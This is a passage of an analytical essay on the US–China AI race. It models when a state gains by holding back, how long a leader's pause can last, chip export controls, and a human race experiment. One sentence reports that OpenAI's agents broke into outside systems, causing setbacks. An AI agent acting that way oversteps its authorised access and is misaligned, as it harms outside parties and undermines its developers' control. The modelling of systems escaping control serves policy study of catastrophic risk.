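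When *r* is 0, the condition simplifies to *q* ≥ (1 − *p*)*V*/(*pL*). By holding back, the state gives up (1 − *p*)*V* whatever the rival does, but it avoids the expected loss *pL* only if the rival holds back too. The required *q* falls quickly as the risk rises. At a risk of 20 percent, a state can do better by holding back even if it thinks its rival will probably race. Below 10 percent, even certainty that the rival will hold back is not enough, because the state would want to build if it had no rival.

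This calculation treats the rival's choice as independent of the state's. If the rival would certainly race whenever the state did, racing would always lead to a mutual race, worth −1.8 with *p* at 20 percent and *r* at 0. At the same values, restraint is worth 0 if the rival follows and −2.6 if it doesn't. The state should therefore hold back if it thinks the rival is at least 31 percent likely to follow, compared with 44 percent when the choices are independent.

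Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect one state's restraint to have some such influence. A model of companies in Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) gives less reason for hope. It follows three laboratories from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In Gan's illustrative numbers, this takes 18 months when they race and would take 69 under a common rule. If one laboratory alone adopts the slower pace, the others slow down only partly. Gan adds that their response depends on how the prize is divided and need not reinforce restraint at all.

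A state may also have more than one rival. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most of those projects will never matter, but even a few serious ones greatly reduce the chance that every rival holds back. If three rivals each have an independent 70 percent chance of holding back, the chance that all three do is only 34 percent.

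### A safe rival, a hostile rival and a distant one

So far, defeat has cost the state exactly as much as victory would bring it, and the rival's system has been exactly as risky as its own. To separate these beliefs, let *D* be what the state loses if the rival wins and keeps control of its system, and let *p*₂ be the chance that the rival's system escapes. With *r* at 0, holding back against a racing rival then costs the state

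½[(1 − *p*)*V* + (1 − *p*₂)*D* − (*p* − *p*₂)*L*].

The next table gives the required *q* when the state's own risk is 20 percent, *V* is 1 and *L* is 9.

| What the rival's victory would cost the state | Rival's risk 10% | Rival's risk 20% | Rival's risk 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (*D* = 0) | any | 29% | 57% |
| As much as winning would gain (*D* = 1) | 29% | 44% | 62% |
| Three times as much (*D* = 3) | 57% | 62% | 69% |
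| As much as a catastrophe (*D* = 9) | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Two governments can therefore agree about the technology and about how likely the rival is to race, yet make opposite decisions because they disagree about what life under the rival's dominance would be like. This belief has several parts. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, the winner's advantage *W* covers the hostility between the two states, the benefits that spill over to the loser, and how quickly victory turns into military power. A hostile winner is less frightening if gaining that military power takes a decade.

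The table also shows that the rival's incompetence and its dominance are partly alternative dangers, because a rival can't rule the world with a system that has escaped from it. Someone who is nearly sure that a Chinese superintelligence would escape should therefore consider Chinese rule unlikely. People who count both dangers in full are counting some of the same futures twice. In the bottom row the distinction doesn't matter, because the state considers defeat as bad as catastrophe.

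In the other rows, a state gains if its rival's system becomes safer, and it can work towards this without trusting the rival. Rendall and colleagues argue that every country has a reason to give away its solutions to the alignment problem, as the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. If sharing let a state in the second row cut its rival's risk from 40 to 10 percent, the state would need only a 29 percent chance of the rival's restraint instead of 62 percent. A state in the bottom row would gain nothing by sharing.

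The size of the state's lead also matters, because a rival that races but cannot finish while the state holds back does no more harm in that time than one that restrains itself. In the original example, with a 20 percent risk and *r* at 0, a state that is certain its rival is racing should still hold back for any period in which it gives the rival less than a 56 percent chance of finishing, provided that it can resume work afterwards. Its lead shrinks while it waits, so it can't repeat this reasoning indefinitely.

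How far behind a rival is and how hostile it is also help to predict whether it will take the gamble. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) analyses when states deploy a risky technology before they have learned to make it safe. If the two sides are only moderately adversarial, or if the laggard is not very capable, the laggard does not use the technology unless it catches up with the leader. A laggard is dangerous when it is both highly hostile and highly capable. An official who thinks that China is hostile but far behind, or close behind but only moderately hostile, therefore has some reason to raise *q*.

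### If the rival would ruin everyone anyway

Fatalists accept that the danger is enormous but think caution is pointless. They argue that if the rival is going to build a system that destroys everyone, a state saves nobody by refusing to build its own. Tan (2025) formalizes this argument in *The Suicide Region*, where nations prefer a slim chance of survival as the first mover to "certain doom" as the follower. In the Lowy Institute's popular version, the rational move is to ignore the risk, because both sides share the danger of extinction and only the winner gets the prize.

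The argument has a gap, because a catastrophe caused by the rival would also destroy whatever the state hoped to win. The factor (1 − *p*) in the formula for a racing rival therefore shrinks the advantages and disadvantages of restraint by the same proportion. With *r* at 1 and *L* at 9*V*, holding back is better by 1.75 at a risk of 50 percent, by 0.71 at 90 percent and by 0.08 at 99 percent. With *r* at 0, racing is better by 0.50, 0.10 and 0.01 at the same risks. Growing pessimism makes the choice matter less, but it never turns a reason for restraint into a reason for racing.

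A fixed cost of restraint can change the answer, as in the earlier example of lost tax revenue. But racing also has costs, such as data centres. If these come to 0.1 and *r* is 0, the state should stop racing once the risk passes 90 percent, even though its rival carries on. So a fatalist has to show that restraint costs more than racing.

The Lowy Institute's advice to ignore the risk also goes further than Tan's formula supports. The size of the catastrophe cancels out, as in Tan's other paper, but its probability remains. Deploying first is worthwhile when the value of the prize, *V*, exceeds *I*/(1 − *p*), where *I* is the cost of deploying and *p* is the probability of catastrophe. If *I* is 1, the prize must be worth more than 2 at a risk of 50 percent and more than 10 at 90 percent.

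The same distinction matters for Tan's expectation that "warning shots", disasters that are serious but not fatal to humanity, would have little effect on the race. Tan reasons that they would raise the players' estimate of how bad a catastrophe could be, and that this estimate cancels out. But an accident that made both governments think the next system more likely to escape would raise the value at which deploying becomes worthwhile. Tan's argument is stronger when each side thinks its own safety work is better, because an accident then gives each a stronger reason to win the race.

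In Tan's equations, a follower whose rival succeeds gets zero, which is no worse than if nobody had built anything. The payoffs also leave out the loss of sovereignty that makes the Lowy Institute's version so alarming, although it appears in the text. Including it would strengthen the case for racing, but the argument would then be about intolerable defeat, which depends on how the winner would behave and is unrelated to shared extinction.

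The fatalist's most doubtful step is to assume that the rival will race. When *r* is 0 and the risk is 90 percent, a state should hold back if there is even a 1.2 percent chance that its rival will do the same, because mutual restraint would save so much and victory is so unlikely to be worth having. Someone who believes that superintelligence would almost certainly ruin everyone should therefore be unusually willing to hold back in the hope that the rival does too. Only near-certainty that the rival will race removes this reason for restraint, and such certainty is harder to justify if the rival can also see the danger.

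### Knowing how strong the rival is

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) found in *Racing to the Precipice* that better information can do harm. In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. No team can stop, so restraint means taking more precautions. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *µ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

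A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to the other teams, where *e* is enmity. When *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. For two teams, the formulas give these chances of disaster.

| Enmity, *e* | Range of capability, *µ* | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
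| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

A team that doesn't know its own strength has no special reason to take risks. Once it knows it is weak, it cuts precautions to compensate. If both capabilities are public, the stronger team always wins, and it takes only as much care as its lead allows. With *e* at 1, disaster is certain if the teams are tied and impossible if the lead is 1 or more. Ignorance is the safest condition in all three rows, but the last row shows that full information can be safer than partial information when capability matters little and enmity is moderate.

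The percentages are averages over lucky and unlucky draws, so they don't show what a particular pair of states would learn. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) find in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that states that discover each other's capabilities may compete less if they are far apart, or compete harder at the expense of safety if they are close. They also find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely. Tan expects monitoring to have similar effects. A leader that can see its rival won't be ready for a long time has room to be careful, but a laggard that sees the leader about to finish may deploy an unsafe system in self-defence.

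Deliberate ignorance is a weak policy, however. Armstrong and colleagues doubt that anyone could do much to control what the teams know, and they note that secrecy makes trust harder to build. The kind of information that spreads also matters. In Gan's model, laboratories that publish all their findings immediately slow down to the pace they would choose together, because nobody can get ahead by going faster. Getting a rival's methods therefore removes the reason to race, even though learning that the rival is close encourages racing. Gan grants that real laboratories publish late and keep some work private, and that foreign rivals read what they publish.

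States may also be unable to see whether a rival has abandoned restraint. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model firms that can hide new capabilities for a fixed lag before deploying them. A firm that is supposed to keep pace with safety research can then race in secret during the lag, and its rival responds only after the racing firm has gained a lead. With the same values as in the earlier example, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard, their formulas give the longest lag at which firms can sustain keeping pace with safety research.

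| Hazard once a firm outruns safety | Longest lag, in the model's units of time |
|---|---|
| below 0.5 | keeping pace fails at any lag |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | any lag |

In the middle rows, each firm holds back because it expects the other to notice and retaliate, a threat that secrecy weakens. In the bottom row, each firm keeps pace with safety whatever it sees, so it doesn't need to watch its rival. The practical advantage of unconditional caution is that it still works when intelligence is bad. Even so, joint racing remains an equilibrium at every lag, and firms that expect a race may still end up racing.

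A harder kind of uncertainty concerns what sort of rival it is. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study two firms that can each stop for good, and suppose that either might be "crazy", meaning that it will never stop. A rational firm would prefer to stop if its rival did. If they race forever, disaster is certain. In the paper's numerical example, when news of a rival's stop takes two units of time to arrive on average, the outcome depends on the chance each firm gives to the other's being rational:

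- Below about 9 percent, every equilibrium ends in disaster.
- Between about 9 and 17 percent, the firms may stop immediately or race to disaster, depending on what they expect of each other.
- Above about 17 percent, two rational firms become less and less likely to race forever as trust grows.

These thresholds are low because mutual stopping lets both firms keep their profits safely, and racing eventually destroys them. The numbers are illustrative, but they lead to the same conclusion as the calculation for *q*, which is that a little trust is enough to justify stopping when the danger is great enough.

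Faster news of whether a rival has stopped doesn't always help such firms stop. Suppose each firm thinks there is about an 8 percent chance that its rival is rational. If news takes more than 2.3 units of time on average, both can still stop at an agreed moment, because waiting for proof that the other has stopped would be worse for each than stopping. With somewhat faster news, each prefers to wait until it sees the other stop, so neither does. Stopping becomes possible again when the average delay falls below about 0.56, because a firm can then go first and expect a rational rival to notice soon and follow. For two governments, modestly better intelligence could therefore undo a simultaneous halt, though with much better intelligence they wouldn't need one.

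### What Washington and Beijing seem to intend

The public record gives China more reason to expect the United States to race than it gives the United States to expect the same of China. According to Rendall and colleagues, Donald Trump has proclaimed "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and his administration has announced that it is pursuing global AI dominance. They conclude that only Washington appears to be promoting the story of a race to superintelligence, and that China does not yet seem bent on racing. They see neither the secrecy nor the controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race.

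Rendall and colleagues quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people and organisations associated with the United States have constructed and promoted almost all of the narrative about a Chinese race for superintelligence. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which know more than the public and stand to gain from competitive policies. Rendall and colleagues compare them with interest groups that exaggerated foreign threats in the past. This is a good reason to discount what the companies say about China, but it isn't evidence of what China is doing. How much a government talks about a race doesn't show how hard it is trying to win one.

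The United States may be an example of the second. Its government has repeatedly loosened export controls on advanced chips and allowed Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that Washington has not consistently been racing, since a government determined to win at any cost would be unlikely to supply its rival with chips.

American companies have also shown interest in slowing down together. Fudenberg and Koh recount that an interviewer at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In September Amodei called for slower development to let safety research catch up, and Hassabis, Sam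 Altman and Elon Musk soon voiced support. These are the preferences of players in an assurance game. They should raise China's estimate of *q* a little, although the companies can't commit the government and none of them promised to stop alone.

American policy offers less reassurance. On 29 September 2026, six leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan points out that it has no penalties and does not limit how fast they develop AI. Someone in Beijing could reasonably conclude from the accord that American systems will be somewhat safer, which lowers *p*₂, but not that they will arrive later.

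There is also evidence against the benign view of China. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, the chief executive of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, publicly set out a path to superintelligence as the company's goal. Rendall and colleagues themselves cite an NBC News report from the following month with a headline about China starting to talk about superintelligence. A company's ambition is not a state's policy, but the same is true of the American companies whose statements feed the idea of a race on the other side. Official silence is only weak evidence for the benign view, because a government planning a secret sprint would also keep quiet. The lack of a visible mobilisation is better evidence, because a project of that size would need data centres that are hard to hide.

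Suppose an American official reads all this and puts the chance of Chinese restraint at 60 percent. With a 20 percent risk of escape and *r* at 0, that justifies holding back if a Chinese victory would be about as bad for the United States as its own victory would be good, but not if the official thinks a Chinese victory would be three times as bad as that, or as bad as losing control. Better evidence about China's intentions would therefore not settle the argument between many hawks and doves, because they disagree at least as much about what China would do with a victory.

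An estimate of 60 percent may not stay accurate either. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if people come to believe there is a race, even if it isn't racing now. A country that moves slowly because it lacks chips also looks much like one that has chosen to be careful. Which of the two China is matters little for a decision about the next few months but a great deal over several years, because a country that is only short of chips will speed up as soon as it can get them.

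## How long a leading state can hold back alone

A leading state can hold back until a racing rival could finish, so how cautious it can be on its own depends on how long its lead would last if it stopped.

Estimates of America's lead over China agree fairly well. In October 2026, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, put it at about six months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). Dan Wang's essay *America and China*, published a month later in the Hoover Institution's Freedom Frequency, gives six to nine months. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for domestic regulation, gives four to eight months.

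These figures all compare the two countries when both are going at full speed. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) points out that a government thinking of slowing down needs to know what the gap would become if it did. The paper separates what China achieves with its own chips, talent and data from what it gets from the United States through smuggled chips, espionage and distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers). If American progress stopped, China would soon have less to copy. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, roughly twice the current lead.

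### Why a halted leader has about a year

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, builds this estimate into a model in *Agreements Have a Clock*. The follower advances in two ways. Its own research adds a steady amount, *a*, each month, and diffusion from the leader closes a fixed share, δ (delta), of whatever gap remains. If the leader halts when the gap is *G*, the follower draws level after

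ln(1 + *u*)/δ months,

where *u* = δ*G*/*a* is the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment of the halt.

For a six-month lead to last 12 months, *u* has to be about 3.9, which means diffusion must supply four-fifths of the follower's progress at the moment the leader stops. At first the follower closes the gap fast enough to catch up in six months. But most of that speed comes from diffusion, which slows as the gap shrinks. The follower's speed falls to 60 percent of its original level when half the gap is gone, and to 20 percent by the end. A follower that relied entirely on its own research would keep its full speed and catch up in six months.

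Gan takes both the six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's judgments, rather than deriving the 12 months from evidence about China, and then calculates what China's progress must consist of for both figures to be true. In the full model, where research speeds up on both sides, diffusion accounts for 81 percent of the follower's initial progress. The follower's own research runs at only 13 percent of the leader's pace at the same capability and date.

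That is probably too low. In Gan's model, quadrupling the computing power spent on research doubles its pace, so 13 percent of the pace is what the leader could manage with 1.7 percent of its computing power. Wang thinks the United States has about seven times China's computing capacity. Avi Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an analysis for the research organisation Forethought, puts the ratio at about nine. At nine to one, China's own research would run at a third of the American pace if both spent the same share of their computing power on it. Gan also calculates catch-up times for stronger followers with the same six-month lag:

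| Follower's own research, relative to the leader's | Time to catch a halted leader |
|---|---|
| 13% | 12.0 months |
| 27% | 9.1 months |
| 42% | 7.6 months |
| 71% (no diffusion needed) | 6.0 months |

If the nine-to-one ratio is right, the United States could halt alone for eight or nine months instead of twelve, unless Chinese laboratories get much less out of each chip.

### What a pause does to the danger

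Gan measures capability, *F*, on a scale from 0 (automated machine learning engineering) to 1 (AI that surpasses human scientists). As in the model of three laboratories, going from one to the other takes 18 months. The first half of the scale takes 15 months and the second half only three, because better AI speeds up the research.

The danger of a catastrophe has two sources. "State hazard" comes from having a system of a given capability in use, and it builds up month by month. "Step hazard" comes from training a stronger system whose properties nobody knows yet, and it builds up with each gain in capability. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, *S*, which reduces both kinds of hazard at every later level. The total hazard at any moment is

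[*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × speed of progress] × *e*^(−*S*),

where *h* and *k* set how dangerous it is to use and to advance a system at capability *F*. A year of safety research at the usual rate multiplies later hazards by 0.36. A leader with no rival that goes at full speed has a 75 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and three-quarters of the hazard falls in the last three months.

The follower starts six months behind the leader and learns about safety half as fast. In the main version of the model, the first country to reach the top of the scale ends the danger from the other, perhaps by using its AI to intervene. The resulting chances of a global catastrophe are as follows.

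| Length of pause | Leader pauses alone | Both pause |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% |
| 12 months | 29% | 27% |
| 24 months | follower overtakes | 7% |
| 36 months | follower overtakes | 2.3% |

By pausing alone for a year, the leader cuts the risk from 80 to 29 percent and still finishes first. An agreement to pause for the same year would cut it by only two more percentage points. The leader therefore has good reason to pause for that year even without a treaty, whatever the rival does (premise 4). A longer pause depends on the rival, but it would be very valuable. A state that thinks a catastrophe would be nine times as bad as success would be good won't willingly accept a risk above 10 percent, and only the two longer pauses bring the risk below that.

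The solo pause does nearly as well as the mutual one because it comes early. The leader stops at the bottom of the scale, below which systems pose no danger in the model, and the follower spends the whole year reaching that level. Once the leader resumes, it pulls ahead again because the follower's own research is slow.

Computing power keeps doubling every six months during a pause. By the formulas in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a leader that resumes after a year has four times as much computing power and gets through the rest of the scale in about 11 months instead of 18, so the pause delays the finish by only about five months. After a 36-month pause, the rest of the scale takes less than four months. This is the overhang that critics of pauses warn about, but in Gan's model the risk still falls.

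The risk falls because the laboratories use the pause to move the half of their computing power that went into capability research to safety, which makes each year of learning about twice as productive as usual. By the end of a 12-month pause, the safety research alone has reduced all later hazards by almost nine-tenths. If the laboratories instead use the spare computing power to serve customers and do no dedicated safety research, the risk after the same pause is 71 percent.

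The case for pausing depends on how useful a year of safety research would be, and the evidence for Gan's figure is thin. The AI Futures Project guesses that a system of risk assessments and limits would reduce a 75 percent risk to about 40 percent, but it gives these figures only "for the sake of example". Gan uses the same 40 percent as the result of a 12-month pause with no growth in computing power, and sets the productivity of safety research to match, which Gan describes as a modelling assumption. Gan also assumes that lessons from weaker systems keep working on much stronger ones, which Katzke and Futerman give reasons to doubt.

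Gan checks a slower case in which the climb takes 36 months at full speed. The follower still catches a halted leader in about a year, so a pause by the leader alone can't last longer than before. The best such pause begins in month 15 and leaves a 49 percent risk, compared with 87 percent in a race. Mutual pauses of 24 and 36 months lower the risk to 26 and 10 percent. A year's pause by the leader alone reduces the risk less when the dangerous period lasts longer. This doesn't mean that slow progress is more dangerous than fast progress, because Gan sets the leader's own full-speed risk at 75 percent in both cases.

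### If both countries finish

The results are much worse if the leader's success doesn't end the danger from the follower. When both programmes run to completion, the risk is 99 percent in a race and 94 percent if the leader pauses for 12 months. Even a mutual 24-month pause leaves it at 79 percent.

In a race, the leader's own system has a 25 percent chance of staying safe. A total risk of 99 percent therefore means that the follower's system is more than 90 percent likely to cause a catastrophe, and a pause by the leader alone does little to reduce that danger. If the follower learned about safety as fast as the leader, the risk after the solo pause would be 62 percent.

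In the earlier calculation, a high *r* (the chance that an escaped system still causes a catastrophe if it arrives second) strengthened the case for holding back alone. The state there never built a system, so its restraint removed one of the two dangers. Gan's leading state only delays building, so both systems eventually exist. An official who expects the second system to remain dangerous therefore has a reason to give up superintelligence, or to stop the rival from building it, but only a weak reason to delay by a year.

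### A safety rule that raises the risk

The AI Futures Project would rather limit risk than simply pause. Independent assessors with inside access would estimate the risk each company poses, and the government would forbid anything above a threshold such as 1 percent a month. The project argues that extra time is most valuable late, when the systems are most dangerous and also most useful for safety research. A fixed limit on computing power provides most of its extra time early, when the danger is lower.

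Gan tests a ceiling of this kind. The leader slows down just enough to keep its monthly hazard at the ceiling and moves the computing power it saves into safety research. The ceiling lowers the leader's risk from 75 to 65 percent when it has no rival, but raises the global risk from 80 to 97 percent when a follower is racing behind it. The table compares the ceiling with other policies the leader might adopt alone. The two middle columns show whose system causes the catastrophe and don't always add up to the total because of rounding.

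| Leader's policy | Global risk | Leader's system | Follower's system | Global risk if both finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% | 67% | 13% | 99% |
| 12-month pause with safety research | 29% | 19% | 10% | 94% |
| Monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 49% | 47% | 99% |
| Only older models may help with AI research | 87% | 51% | 36% | 97% |
| 5% of computing power for research, 25% for safety | 41% | 11% | 31% | 86% |
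| 0.85% for research, 25% for safety | 67% | 4% | 64% | 67% |

The ceiling slows the leader mainly near the top of the scale, where the hazard is highest. The leader then spends a long time there while the follower, which has no ceiling and still learns from the leader, nearly catches up. At the narrowest point, the follower would draw level in only a month and a half if the leader halted. The world then has two extremely dangerous systems instead of one, and for longer. Letting laboratories use only older models for AI research has a similar effect for the same reason.

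The main counterexample to the idea that a state makes itself safer by reducing the danger from its own systems is a pause that lets a follower get close when systems are already highly capable. A regulator who looked only at domestic companies would think the policy was working, because those companies would cause fewer of the catastrophes. The leader stays ahead throughout, so keeping the lead isn't enough to make the policy safe. If the leader pauses while systems are much less capable, the follower still closes the gap, but this does little harm.

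The counterexample is weaker if a foreign accident harms the state less than its own would. Suppose the state suffers only a share *k* of the full loss when its rival's system escapes. If only the first catastrophe counts, the state's expected loss is proportional to 67 + 13*k* at full speed and 49 + 47*k* under the ceiling, so the ceiling is better for the state when *k* is below about 0.53. For a danger like human extinction, *k* is 1 and the ceiling increases the state's expected loss.

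Gan's ceiling differs from the AI Futures Project's proposal in two ways, so it would be unfair to treat this result as a refutation. The ceiling is fixed, while the proposal would base the limit on what the United States could achieve alone and relax it if China sped up. The ceiling also has a much smaller effect at home than the fall to 40 percent that the AI Futures Project hopes for. But the AI Futures Project concedes that more time at lower capability levels might be better when defences against theft and distillation are weak. It also thinks American companies are far from secure against a foreign state, so this concession applies to the present situation.

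### Slowing down without stopping

A leader that slows its capability research stays ahead as long as it still progresses at least as fast as the follower does through its own research. The follower cannot pass the leader through diffusion alone, because once they are level it has nothing left to copy. In Gan's main case, the leader needs to spend only about 0.86 percent of its computing power on capability research to stay ahead indefinitely. If it spends 0.5 percent on capabilities and 25 percent on safety, the follower passes it after about 20 months.

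The last two rows of the table show that going slower can make things worse. Cutting research from 5 to 0.85 percent of computing power almost eliminates catastrophes from the leader's system, but more than doubles those from the follower's, because the leader then takes 47 months to finish and the follower is close behind near the end. But if both countries finish regardless, the slowest policy is the best in the table. A slow leader gives the follower less to copy, so the follower takes longer and has more time to learn about safety. Whether the leader should pause briefly or go slowly for years therefore depends on whether winning would let it end the danger from the follower's system.

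A rival makes restraint much less effective. Gan finds that, with no rival, American laboratories acting together would spend 0.06 percent of their computing power on capability research and face a 6 percent risk. At that pace, a rival would overtake them within 14 months. If they spend the usual 5 percent on safety, the best constant pace that keeps their lead uses 2.5 percent for capability research and carries a 57 percent risk.

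Parrack is more optimistic about how much a leading state would lose by slowing down. He uses "pacing" to mean running AI research below full speed while continuing to deploy AI. He argues that America's real advantage is its computing power, which would take China years to match, rather than a research lead of a few months. He estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. The United States could then use part of its lead for safety and security, match China's research with a fraction of its own chips, and still have far more AI workers in the economy and the armed forces.

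Parrack's figures also mean that the United States can't go nearly as slowly as Gan's main case suggests. If China devotes half its computing power to research, an American programme with nine times as much must devote about 5.6 percent of its own to research to keep up. A single laboratory with 3.5 times as much must devote about 14 percent. Either share would still leave most of the computing power for other uses. But Parrack says China might pool its chips while American companies keep theirs separate, which would make the comparison between laboratories less favourable to the United States.

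He also doubts that full speed is the fastest way forward. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had set OpenAI back weeks to months by late 2026, after its agents broke into outside systems. A steadier pace that avoided such setbacks might add little or no delay.

A leader that is overtaken can still finish first. In Gan's main case, a leader that pauses alone for 36 months falls behind after 12, but still reaches the top of the scale first, in month 39.6. The follower has nobody to copy once it is in front, and its own research is too slow to finish before the leader resumes and passes it. For about two years, however, the follower has the stronger AI, which could be disastrous if it can use that AI for attacks. The leader's recovery also depends on the follower being weak. If the follower's own research ran at a third of the leader's pace, as the nine-to-one ratio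 suggests, then by the same formulas it would finish in about month 34, before the leader resumed.

### Making the lead last longer

A government can buy more time by slowing the follower's own research or by reducing what it learns from the leader. *Agreements Have a Clock* gives these results for a leader that pauses alone for as long as it can stay ahead:

| Change | Follower's catch-up time | Global risk after the longest pause |
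|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 29% |
| Growth of the follower's research capacity halved | 13.3 months | 24% |
| Follower's own research 25% slower | 13.5 months | 24% |
| Diffusion halved | 14.9 months | 18% |

Halving diffusion lengthens the pause by 2.9 months and lowers the risk by 11 percentage points. About four of those points come from a weaker follower and the other seven from the longer pause. Gan does not model what any of these measures would cost or whether a government could carry them out.

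Chip controls mainly slow the follower's own research. The United States tightened them on 19 November 2026, after earlier decisions had let more chips reach China. Chinese companies had been able to use American chips without importing them by renting access to data centres abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) says the new rule is meant to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions this way.

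*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the rule's licensing requirements. Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips anywhere if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. Linked data centres count as one, so a provider can't stay below the limit by splitting the work across sites. Data centres that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American-owned customers.

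If the rule halved the growth of China's research capacity, the gain in Gan's model would be about 1.3 months. But the gain depends on how much of China's progress comes from its own research. In a simpler version of the model with constant research speeds, a 10 percent cut in either own research or diffusion adds about 0.6 months when a six-month lead lasts 12 months. If the same lead would last only eight and a half months, the cut in own research still adds about 0.6 months, but the cut in diffusion adds less than 0.3. So chip controls are more useful against a rival with strong research of its own, and security is more useful against one that mostly copies.

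tilmanr and Schaeffer single out distillation because it may contribute a great deal to Chinese capabilities and is comparatively easy to do something about. Theft is a harder problem, and Gan's model understates it. Diffusion in the model closes about a tenth of the gap each month, whereas a spy who copied a finished model could close all of it in a day. The November rule does not help here. It formally removed an export-control category for the files that make up a trained model (its "weights"), left over from a Biden-era rule that the government had already decided not to enforce, and a licence requirement would not have stopped a thief anyway.

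Poor security also weakens the case for racing. The AI Futures Project warns that if China can steal whatever American companies build, a race to superhuman AI might just give China the same systems shortly afterwards. Slowing down while improving security could leave the United States with a larger lead when AI becomes superhuman than racing would.

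## Whether states see the danger at home and act on it

The state in these calculations knows its risks, weighs them correctly and decides how fast its companies may go. Premise 5 is that real states can do the same. Two researchers have watched ordinary people play a small version of the race, and there is a good deal of evidence from 2026 about what companies and governments do.

### Players who bear their own risk

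The deadlock payoffs given earlier come from the experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, which Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han published in July 2026. They recruited people online, paired them up and gave each person the role of a company in a technology race, and 340 people finished the experiment.

In each round a player chose safe development, which moved the company forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps and paid more. A race lasted at least five rounds and about nine on average. Whoever had gone further at the end won 100 points, worth £2, but then risked a "setback" that wiped out all their earnings. The chance of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group, multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development.

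A setback harmed only the player who suffered it, which gives a selfish player the most reason to be careful. The table gives the expected score for players who make the same choice in every round.

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against safe | Safe against unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

For such players the race is a deadlock at 10 percent and an assurance game at 60 and 90 percent. In the last row they gain very little by answering unsafe play with unsafe play, and a great deal if both stay safe.

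Players chose unsafe development in 64 percent of rounds when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and in 56 percent of rounds both when it was 60 percent and when it was 90 percent. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted, before collecting any data, that people would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60, but they found no difference. A player's general attitude to risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, did not predict how that player would behave either. A player in the 90 percent group who chose unsafe development at the average rate and won had about an even chance of losing everything.

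This doesn't show that the players ignored the danger, because real players could mix safe and unsafe rounds. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 percent, one unsafe round is enough to beat an opponent who always plays safe. That round carries a 10 percent risk and is worth about 99 points, compared with 59 for staying safe. Against an opponent who takes risks in five rounds, taking them in six is worth about 46 points, compared with 7 for taking none. Once others are taking risks, doing the same can score higher than staying safe, even when the danger is very high.

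The players did respond to each other. Those who had just played safe had nearly twice the odds of playing unsafe next if their opponent had just played unsafe. The study's title comes from a weaker result, that players who had fallen behind were more willing to take risks. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for this only after their planned tests had failed. Only one of their two full statistical models shows a significant effect, and that effect applies to pairs in which both players had just played safe. The game's rules could also explain the result without any fear of defeat. Only winners could suffer a setback, so a player who expected to lose could collect the higher pay for unsafe rounds at no risk. A state that is behind has no such protection if its AI can escape after its rival's AI has arrived.

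All this is thin evidence about governments. The players were 28 on average, 44 percent were South African, and they were competing for £2. Governments have advisers, more time and far more to lose. The researchers also added the 10 percent group later, and South Africans made up 69 percent of it but only 23 percent of the 60 percent group. The difference between 64 and 56 percent is no longer statistically significant after adjusting for the players' backgrounds and pairings.

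The players, though, had better information about their risk than any government has. They saw the exact risk on the screen in every round, whereas officials hear estimates of the chance of losing control that range from 0.01 percent to over 90 percent. Seeing the risk clearly wasn't enough to make these players hold back, so better information alone may not restrain governments either.

### One country, several companies

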